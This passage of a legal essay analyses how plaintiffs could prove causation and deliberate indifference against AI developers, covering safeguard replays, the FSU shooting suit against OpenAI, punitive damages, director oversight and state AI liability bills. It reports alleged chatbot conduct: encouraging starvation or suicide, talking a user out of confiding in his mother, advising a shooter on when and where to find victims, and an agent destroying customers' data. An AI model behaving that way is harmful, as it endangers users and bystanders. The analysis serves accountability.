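Releasing a model is like hiring an employee, because any harm the model does to users depends on the decision to release it. A plaintiff therefore has to identify what was wrong with the release. Suppose a developer skips its usual cybersecurity tests and the model later encourages a user to starve herself. Skipping the tests was careless, but they would have revealed nothing about eating disorders. If the developer had instead seen the model praise starvation in a tenth of its test conversations and released it anyway, the link to the harm would be much stronger than in *Bryan County*. Those tests would have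 shown the same model behaving the same way, whereas Burns's misdemeanors were a rough guide to how he would behave as a deputy.

### Replaying the conversation

If a developer has kept the model and the conversation, it can test roughly how the model would have responded with the missing safeguard in place. Engineers can submit the same messages a thousand times without the safeguard and a thousand times with it. Nobody could do this in Canton by repeating the events of 1978 with a better-trained shift commander. The engineers need many runs because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get a good answer once and a terrible one the next time.

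Suppose the model gives a harmful reply in 4 percent of runs without the safeguard and 1 percent with it. In 1,000 runs, that is 40 harmful replies without the safeguard and 10 with it. The safeguard would have prevented 30 of the 40, so there is a 75 percent chance that its absence caused the reply that the plaintiff received:

(4 − 1) / 4 = 75 percent

A civil plaintiff ordinarily has to show that her account is more likely than not, which means a chance above 50 percent. To prove that a missing safeguard caused her harm, she therefore generally has to show that it would have cut the rate of harm by more than half. If the safeguard would have reduced the rate only from 4 percent to 3 percent, the chance that its absence caused her harm is (4 − 3) / 4, or 25 percent, and she fails to prove causation, however indifferent the developer was.

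Courts have used similar arithmetic in suits over drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

Even without the safeguard, the model gives a harmless reply 96 percent of the time, so another try with the same defective model would probably have spared the plaintiff with the 25 percent chance. She might object that a model with the safeguard would almost certainly have spared her, since it gives a harmless reply 97 percent of the time. But that figure mostly reflects her bad luck in getting a harmful reply the first time, and the formula is meant to measure what the safeguard adds.

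### What can go wrong with the calculation

The formula assumes that the safeguard never turns a harmless reply into a harmful one. Suppose it prevents all 40 of the original harmful replies but causes 30 new ones in other runs. The rates are still 4 percent without the safeguard and 3 percent with it, yet its absence caused all 40 of the original harmful replies. Without the assumption, 25 percent is only a minimum, which leaves the plaintiff's case neither proved nor disproved.

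The engineers also need to use the plaintiff's own conversation. An average over similar conversations can be badly misleading, as in this invented example with equal numbers of two kinds of user:

| Users | Harmful replies without the safeguard | Harmful replies with it | Chance that its absence caused a given harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who mention suicide openly | 6 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent |
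| Those who only hint at it | 2 percent | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| Both together | 4 percent | 1 percent | 75 percent |

The average of 75 percent is wrong for everyone. Using it would compensate people who only hinted at suicide, whom the safeguard would not have helped.

Small samples also make causation hard to prove. A difference between four harmful replies in 100 runs and one in another 100 could easily be chance, but the same rates over 10,000 runs each would be hard to attribute to chance. Extra runs cost a developer little, so a court should be suspicious of a developer that stopped at 100.

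Long conversations pose the most serious difficulty. If a user receives 200 replies over several months, and each independently has a 4 percent chance of being harmful, he is almost certain to receive at least one harmful reply. If the safeguard lowers the chance to 1 percent per reply, he still has an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one. If a single harmful reply was enough to cause the injury, the chance that the missing safeguard made the difference is only about 13 percent. But the safeguard also reduces the expected number of harmful replies from eight to two, which could matter a great deal if the injury came from months of repetition. Either side could therefore use the same test results, depending on how the chatbot caused the injury.

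A replay also keeps the user's later messages as he wrote them, although a better reply on Monday might have changed what he wrote on Tuesday. Engineers could have a second model play the user, but they would be guessing how a person would have behaved, which is the difficulty the justices recognized in *Canton*. The most reliable replay covers one reply at a time, with everything before it held fixed.

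Some evidence may be gone by the time of trial. Many chatbots remember facts from earlier conversations, so engineers need the stored memory as it was on the day of the harm, along with the instructions and filters then in use. Users delete conversations, and developers retire models, though they can keep the weights. Once a suit begins, a court can order a developer to preserve them. If electronic evidence disappears anyway, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it, which a routine deletion would not show.

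The safeguard in the comparison must also be one the developer could have used at the time. A filter invented two years later may work well in a replay, but its absence was not a defect in the earlier safety practices. Because the developer normally has the only copy of the weights, a neutral expert would be a better choice than either side's employees to select the safeguard and run the comparison.

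### When the harm passes through a person

A replay can show what caused a reply, but many of the worst injuries depend on what a person did after reading it. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the missing safeguard caused the reply and a 60 percent chance that the reply led to the user's death. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 45 percent, below the usual threshold of more than 50 percent. A jury that considered each link separately would find each more likely than not, and might hold the developer liable without multiplying the probabilities.

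Courts also ask whether an act by the victim or a third party was so independent that the defendant should no longer be responsible. American courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act. They made exceptions, for example when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental condition that left him unable to resist the impulse. A crime by a third party can also end the defendant's responsibility. But under the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the defendant remains responsible if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that negligently leaves its guests' doors unlocked can still be responsible for a burglary.

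The contractor in *Woodward*, the Illinois jail case, could not escape liability by arguing that the inmate decided to kill himself, because preventing suicide was part of its job. A chatbot's developer has much less control over a user than a jailer has over an inmate, since the user can close the app and talk to someone else. The two situations are more alike if the chatbot has been urging the user not to do that.

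Even when a suicide was foreseeable, the family has to show that the person would probably have lived if the developer had acted properly. Garcia (2025), who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son Sewell died, told a Senate committee that his death was "avoidable". Under *Canton*, she would have needed to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had not had the particular defect. Showing that he might have lived if he had never used a chatbot would not have been enough. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the question.

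Developers will often respond that the user was already suicidal, as OpenAI has about Adam Raine. That is a serious argument, but a person can be in danger for years and still die on a particular night because of what someone tells him. The transcript may show whether the chatbot's replies probably caused the death. If a user writes that he will tell his mother everything that evening, the chatbot talks him out of it, and he dies before morning, a jury has a concrete reason to think a different reply would have mattered. It has much less reason to think so if he ignored what the chatbot wrote and followed a plan he had made months earlier.

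### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed two people and wounded several others. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a food company executive who was on campus for work. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, according to Martin of the Associated Press.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on May 10, 2026. According to News4JAX (2026), her claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence, strict product liability, negligent entrustment and wrongful death. All of them require her to prove causation. CyberScoop reported that she alleges a "direct causal connection" between OpenAI's breach of duty and the injuries.

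In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that Ikner talked with ChatGPT for months and that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them. She also alleges that anyone who read the conversations together would have realized he was planning an attack, and that OpenAI failed to build a model that would alert a human. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims. An OpenAI spokesperson denied wrongdoing.

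These allegations describe several possible causes, some stronger than others. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT explained how to load and operate a shotgun shortly before the attack, but also that the shotgun did not fire and that Ikner went back to his car for a handgun. The advice about the shotgun may have given him confidence, but by her account no one was shot with it. ChatGPT's alleged explanation of the handgun is more relevant, though OpenAI could argue that he would have found the same facts in a manual.

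The alleged advice on time and place looks like a better basis for causation. Chabba was a visitor, so an attack at another hour or in another building might well have missed him. That alone would show only but-for causation, as would whatever brought him to campus that day. But advice on finding more victims makes it more likely that someone will be hit, so the harm to Chabba would be closely related to what was wrong with the reply. Joshi would still need evidence that Ikner followed the advice and had not already chosen the time and place himself.

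The claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone depends on a longer chain of events. A system would have had to flag the conversations, a reviewer would have had to recognize the danger, and the police would have had to act in time. By Joshi's account, Ikner reached a campus garage at about 11:00 a.m. and began the attack just before noon. Even an excellent review team would probably have been too late if the first clear warning came in the garage, but Joshi's claim is much stronger if that warning came weeks earlier. The same questions arise in the Tumbler Ridge suits, where OpenAI had eight months between banning the shooter's account and the attack.

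Replaying the conversations may be difficult in Joshi's case. Her complaint discusses both GPT-4o and a preview version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI planned to retire in July 2025, about ten months before Joshi sued. The parties would need to establish which model wrote each reply and whether OpenAI still has that model.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. In response to a separate defense, Joshi argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August a survivor filed a second federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped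 plan fatal campus attack*). No reported ruling has decided whether either suit can go to trial.

### Knowing about misuse and continuing the service

Two Supreme Court decisions look helpful to a developer whose users commit crimes. The earlier, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Turkey that killed Nawras Alassaf. His family sued social media companies under a federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. They alleged that the Islamic State used the platforms to recruit and raise money, that the platforms' algorithms recommended its posts, and that the companies did too little to remove them.

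The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The companies had treated the group's accounts like any others, and the link between their services and this attack was remote. The group's use of the platforms and the companies' weak efforts to stop it were not enough to make the companies liable (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

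In the second case, the company, Cox Communications, received far more specific warnings. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices reporting that particular connections had been used to share music illegally. Under Cox's system of warnings and suspensions, a subscriber could lose service after thirteen notices. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said that its system had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

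On March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Showing that the provider knew about infringement and did too little to stop it is not enough.

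Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting. In her view, a court may treat someone as intending a result if he goes ahead knowing that it is substantially certain, as when a man hands a gun to someone he is sure will shoot a person with it. But Cox knew only which connection people had used and could not tell who in a household or dormitory they were. She wrote that the evidence showed at most that Cox was "indifferent," which is not enough to make someone an aider and abettor.

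Deliberate indifference would therefore impose liability in cases where aiding and abetting does not. The 163,148 notices gave Cox plenty of warning, and a jury could have found 32 terminations a clearly unreasonable response, though the 98 percent figure would have been a good defense. A plaintiff who sues a developer for aiding a user's crime will have to prove more than deliberate indifference, at least where these decisions apply.

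The two decisions do not settle whether a developer is liable for its own carelessness or for a defective product. Both concerned when one party must answer for another's wrong, one under a terrorism statute and the other under copyright law. Cox also carried data that its subscribers chose to send, while a chatbot composes the reply. Sotomayor relied on a gap in knowledge that does not exist when a developer's staff have read a particular user's plans. The decisions help a developer most when it only supplied a general tool to a user who hid his purpose, and least when the model suggested the crime.

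### Changes by deployers and users

A deployer, a company that builds the model into its own product, often comes between the developer and the injured person. The deployer may write new instructions, connect the model to a payment system, remove a filter or train the model further. Anyone can make such changes to an open-weight model on their own computers, because its developer publishes the weights.

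In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. As Sotomayor recounted in *Cox*, the makers sold to distributors they did not control, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. A developer could make a similar argument about an app maker's customers. That argument would be weaker if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can cut the app off at any time.

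Replays can help to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer, because the developer's share depends on whether the missing precaution would still have worked after the deployer's changes. Suppose a deployer retrains a model on cheerful sales conversations, and the model stops directing suicidal customers to help and gives them a harmful reply in 20 percent of runs. Engineers then repeat the retraining on a version that has the safeguard the developer left out, and the rate is 19 percent, because the retraining destroys most of the safeguard's effect. The chance that the developer's omission caused a given harmful reply is 5 percent. But if a separate filter on the developer's servers would have reduced the rate to 4 percent, the chance that its absence caused the reply is 80 percent.

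That kind of filter does little for an open-weight model, because a user can choose not to install it. The developer's useful precautions come before publication. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, make the safeguards harder to remove, or decide not to publish the weights. Engineers can test either of the first two precautions by making the user's changes to a version of the model built with that precaution. If the plaintiff blames the decision to publish, she faces the problem in *Bryan County*, because no copy could have hurt anyone if the developer had kept the weights private. She would need evidence that this particular harm was plainly obvious, such as a test in which an hour of cheap retraining made the model do what later injured her.

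The developer might argue that the user would have altered a rival's open-weight model if this one had been unavailable. Courts are generally unsympathetic to the argument that someone else would have caused the same harm. The plaintiff may have more trouble finding out what happened. The developer has no logs of a model that runs on the user's laptop, and the user may have deleted both the conversation and the altered weights.

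## Legal routes for applying the standard to private developers

Courts have applied *Canton* to private companies only when those companies do the state's work. Holding an ordinary AI developer to a similar standard requires either law that already covers companies or new legislation. The closest existing standard is the one for punitive damages. The duties of corporate directors rest on similar reasoning but protect different people. Legislators have also proposed rules about a developer's state of mind, although the most explicit would have used recklessness to limit liability.

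### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. A plaintiff can collect them only after proving an ordinary claim, such as negligence or a defective product. Under § 908(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the defendant's conduct must be outrageous because of an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others."

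That wording is very close to deliberate indifference, which *Farmer* treated as equivalent to recklessness. The Supreme Court used almost the same phrase in *Smith v. Wade* (1983), when it let a prisoner collect punitive damages from a guard under Section 1983. Cities do not owe punitive damages under that statute, however, because the Court reasoned in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981) that the punishment would fall on innocent taxpayers. A victim of bad police training must therefore prove deliberate indifference to get any compensation from the city, while a victim of a careless company can usually get compensation without proving it and can use the company's indifference to seek punitive damages as well.

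States define the required fault differently. California's Civil Code § 3294 requires "oppression, fraud, or malice," which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not." Malice includes intent to injure as well as "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others." Oppression requires conscious disregard of a person's rights, and fraud covers deliberate lies and concealment.

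California's test is stricter than *Canton*'s. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the state's highest court said a person consciously disregards safety if he is aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them. As under *Farmer*, an obvious risk that nobody noticed would not be enough. The legislature added the word "despicable" in 1987, so the conduct must also be contemptible to reasonable people.

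Section 3294 also limits when an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's malice. The plaintiff must show that the employer authorized or ratified the conduct, was itself guilty of malice, oppression or fraud, or had "advance knowledge of the unfitness of the employee" and employed him anyway in conscious disregard of others. If the employer is a corporation, one of these must be true of an officer, director or managing agent. *White v. Ultramar* (1999) defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. A court would look for much the same kind of person under the policymaker rule for cities.

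The rule on unfit employees resembles a claim for deliberately indifferent hiring, as in *Bryan County*. It doesn't directly cover a developer that keeps an unfit model in service, because a model is not an employee. But a plaintiff may not need the rule, since releasing the model is the company's own act. If a vice president with authority over releases saw test results in which the model encouraged suicide and approved the release anyway, the plaintiff could argue that the company itself had acted with malice. That would be harder to argue if only a junior tester had seen the results.

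California does not allow punitive damages in a wrongful death claim, which compensates relatives for their own loss. The dead person's estate has to seek punitive damages in a separate claim for the harm that person suffered before dying.

### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides died. Angulo survived, and he and her estate sued Tesla.

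In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Florida law allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which it defines as recklessness so serious that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights of others. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs' evidence did not meet this standard. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side, the court disagreed because a jury could find from evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot, combined with testimony about its design and warnings, that Tesla had consciously disregarded known risks.

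The risk was known before 2019. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such software to the roads it was designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering on highways, but the software also worked on roads with intersections. The board's recommendation would be strong evidence of notice under *Connick*, because it identified the same kind of failure and the safeguards that might have prevented it. A manual that customers are known to ignore is a weak response to the risk, much like the written suicide procedures in *Woodward*.

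Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the group's lawyers argued that the award had no legal basis and noted that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

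The driver's share of fault is not a persuasive argument by itself, because the percentages divide responsibility for one crash, while punitive damages depend on what Tesla knew and did. A company can be the lesser cause of an accident after ignoring years of warnings. The objection to the size of the award is stronger. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater, with exceptions for some profit-driven conduct. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to limit the award to three times the net compensation if it did not throw the award out. That limit would leave about $128 million.

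*Benavides* is relevant to AI developers because the dangerous product was software that acted on its own in ways its maker could foresee. If the verdict survives, a warning in the terms of service may do little to protect a developer that advertises its agent as able to work unsupervised.

### The social media trials

A young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, sued Google and Meta, alleging that features of YouTube and Instagram such as endless scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications had made her a compulsive user and damaged her mental health. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta owed 70 percent of each amount. Hers was the first case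 in a large coordinated group to reach a verdict.

The jury considered fault at two levels. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors decided whether the company was negligent and whether it knew or should reasonably have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. On a separate *Verdict Form*, they decided whether clear and convincing evidence showed that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They answered yes to all of these questions for Meta and also found malice, oppression or fraud by YouTube.

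Much of the evidence came from Meta's own files. The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury a document about winning teenagers by bringing them in "as tweens," and another reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Users were supposed to be at least 13. By the account of The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, which represented her, there was also:

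- a 2015 estimate that more than 4 million Instagram users were under 13;
- a Meta-sponsored study of 1,000 teenagers, which found that those with past trauma were the most vulnerable to addiction and that parental controls did little once they were dependent;
- a message in which an employee described Instagram as "like a drug."

The study is the strongest of these as evidence of conscious disregard, because it identified both the people at risk and a safeguard that was not working. The employee's message shows only that one person had a low opinion of the product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. The companies also argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

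On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. A press release from the plaintiff's side, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. That phrase comes from § 3294. Kuhl also rejected a defense under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what users post. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she reasoned that Section 230 does not address a company's own design choices.

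Meta appealed the *K.G.M.* verdict on July 7, and Google planned to appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Other juries have had few chances to decide similar claims. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reported in November that in later test cases the companies had settled or the plaintiffs had dropped their claims. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor Bansal interviewed, thought the companies had decent defenses on causation but didn't want to try them on a jury. Settlements set no precedent, so *K.G.M.* remains a single trial verdict under appeal.

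State governments can also punish a company without proving that it injured any particular child. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about safety. The $375 million penalty covered 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. On August 6, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people, including $420 million for treatment (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Meta has said it will appeal.

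Later that month, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states, with 30 percent of it conditional on YouTube and TikTok taking similar steps (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*). Mealey's reported that a federal judge approved the deal on August 26. These cases are further from deliberate indifference than *K.G.M.* because they depend largely on deception. A developer that openly admitted a danger and did nothing about it might avoid a deception claim even though it was clearly indifferent.

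### Directors who ignore red flags

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. This is called a Caremark claim, after *In re Caremark* (1996), a decision in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Caremark was a health care company that had paid about $250 million after authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He expected shareholders to win rarely, because only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show bad faith.

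Delaware's highest court adopted that approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders can win by showing that directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. The shareholders in *Stone* lost, even though their bank had paid $50 million in penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank's board had a reasonable reporting system, and the system's failure did not prove bad faith.

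In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, the shareholder alleged the other kind of failure, that the board had no system for monitoring the company's most important risk. Blue Bell had complied with some food safety rules, and its managers reported to the board on general operations. The court held that the directors still had to make their own effort to monitor food safety.

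The 2021 decision in *In re Boeing* applied the same reasoning to an automated system. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let a shareholder suit against the directors proceed. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' allegations that the board had no committee or regular process for airplane safety, and that after the first crash the directors relied on management's assurances and let the plane keep flying.

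In *Boeing*, Zurn treated the first crash as a red flag that the board had ignored. Red flags resemble notice in *Connick*, because in both cases decision-makers learn that their existing arrangements are failing, and inaction then becomes a choice. A board with no safety reporting resembles a city that arms its officers without training them. Shareholders could make the *Marchand* argument if an AI developer's directors never ask for safety test results, and the *Boeing* argument if the directors read that an agent has repeatedly destroyed customers' data and do nothing.

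The required state of mind is still harder to prove than deliberate indifference under *Canton*. Directors who honestly failed to understand a warning have not acted in bad faith, even if they should have understood it. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply *Caremark* to lawful business risks, such as the subprime mortgage exposure in *In re Citigroup* (2009). A shareholder's claim is therefore stronger if the developer broke a law than if it took a lawful risk on an undertested model. A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to corporate officers, so a shareholder could also bring this claim against an executive in charge of safety.

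This route does not compensate victims, because directors owe the duty to the company. If they breach it, the company can sue them for the resulting fines, settlements and lost sales. The directors are unlikely to sue themselves, so the law lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf. In *Boeing*, the directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million. The families of the 346 people who died had to bring their own claims against the company.

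OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people and a stated public benefit. This requirement doesn't let victims sue the directors, because Delaware law expressly provides that directors owe no duty to any person based on that person's interest in the public benefit.

### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

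Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois legislature on February 4, 2026. The bill provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met certain conditions. It would have given developers a defense against claims that victims could already bring, without creating a new right to sue.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) contains several provisions that would have mattered in court:

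- **Covered developers.** The bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.
- **Covered harms.** These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or through autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human.
- **Fault.** The defense was unavailable if the developer "intentionally or recklessly" caused the harm. The bill did not define recklessness.
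- **Documents.** The developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. It also had to publish a report on its test results at release.
- **Similar models.** The document requirements did not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.
- **Other ways to comply.** A developer with a similar protocol could agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or let a federal agency test its models. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also count.
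- **Expiry.** The act would stop applying if federal law established overlapping requirements.

The bill's threshold for covered harms had the strange result of making it harder to sue over larger disasters. If a chemical attack using a careless developer's model killed 99 people, their families could sue for ordinary negligence, but if it killed 100, the families would have to show recklessness. Most of the suits now pending against OpenAI concern one person or a few, so the bill would not have affected them.

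The bill did not define recklessness, so judges would have had to choose between its civil and criminal meanings. The civil meaning would have come close to applying *Canton* to developers, while the criminal meaning would have been closer to *Farmer*, which requires actual awareness. The bill also referred to recklessly causing the harm rather than to reckless safety practices, so a developer could have argued that it was reckless in general but not about the particular disaster that occurred.

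The document requirements were easy to meet. The protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release," so it could arguably abandon the promised monitoring afterward and keep its defense. The exception for similar models is also troubling because, in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, changes that each looked harmless had a worse effect when combined.

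The provision on other ways to comply had a drafting problem. A qualifying developer would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)," which contained the fault condition as well as the document requirements. Read literally, this might have protected even a reckless developer that had signed a federal testing agreement. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because the bill's official summary applied the provision only to the document requirements.

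### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

Two law professors criticized the bill to Munis. Anat Lior pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and she thought intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases. Gabriel Weil objected to the bill's central exchange, in which a developer would publish some documents and receive almost complete protection from liability for extreme events. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies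 from liability (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). However, the pollsters asked about an exemption, and the bill kept liability for recklessness, so people might have answered differently if told the actual terms.

Anthropic backed SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have held developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Munis describes this liability as not depending on recklessness. The two bills thus covered mostly different victims, and a state could in theory have passed both.

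SB 3444 missed its deadline, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*). On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed a separate AI safety bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An auditor's report could become important evidence in private suits, because a developer that ignores a specific criticism in the report has actual notice of it.

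### The RISE Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill concerned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI in their work for clients. If a model's error contributed to a professional's mistake, the developer would be immune from civil liability as long as it had published the model's card and specification and had explained the model's known limits to professionals.

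The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer would also lose it if it did not update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new kind of failure. That deadline is more precise than anything in *Davis*, which leaves a jury to decide how long a defendant may wait. But the developer would only have to disclose the failure, without changing the model.

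California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the state penalize developers but do not change what victims must prove.

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Stalled in May 2026 | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who would use it | Developers, as a defense | Developers, as a defense | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
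| Role of fault | Intent or recklessness defeats the defense | Recklessness or willful misconduct defeats the defense | Generally not required for a penalty | Generally not required for a penalty |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish its safety framework, follow that framework or report a critical incident. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that managers knew of the failure. A developer has a defense for a false statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but the statute gives injured members of the public no such right.

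The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a negligence rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made the law much more like California's and reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

The wording of these laws is further from deliberate indifference than the Illinois bill's, but they may do more to help a plaintiff prove it. Developers must report critical incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company that has filed a report cannot later deny knowing about the incident. But California exempts these reports from its public records law, so victims may have trouble getting them.

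### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

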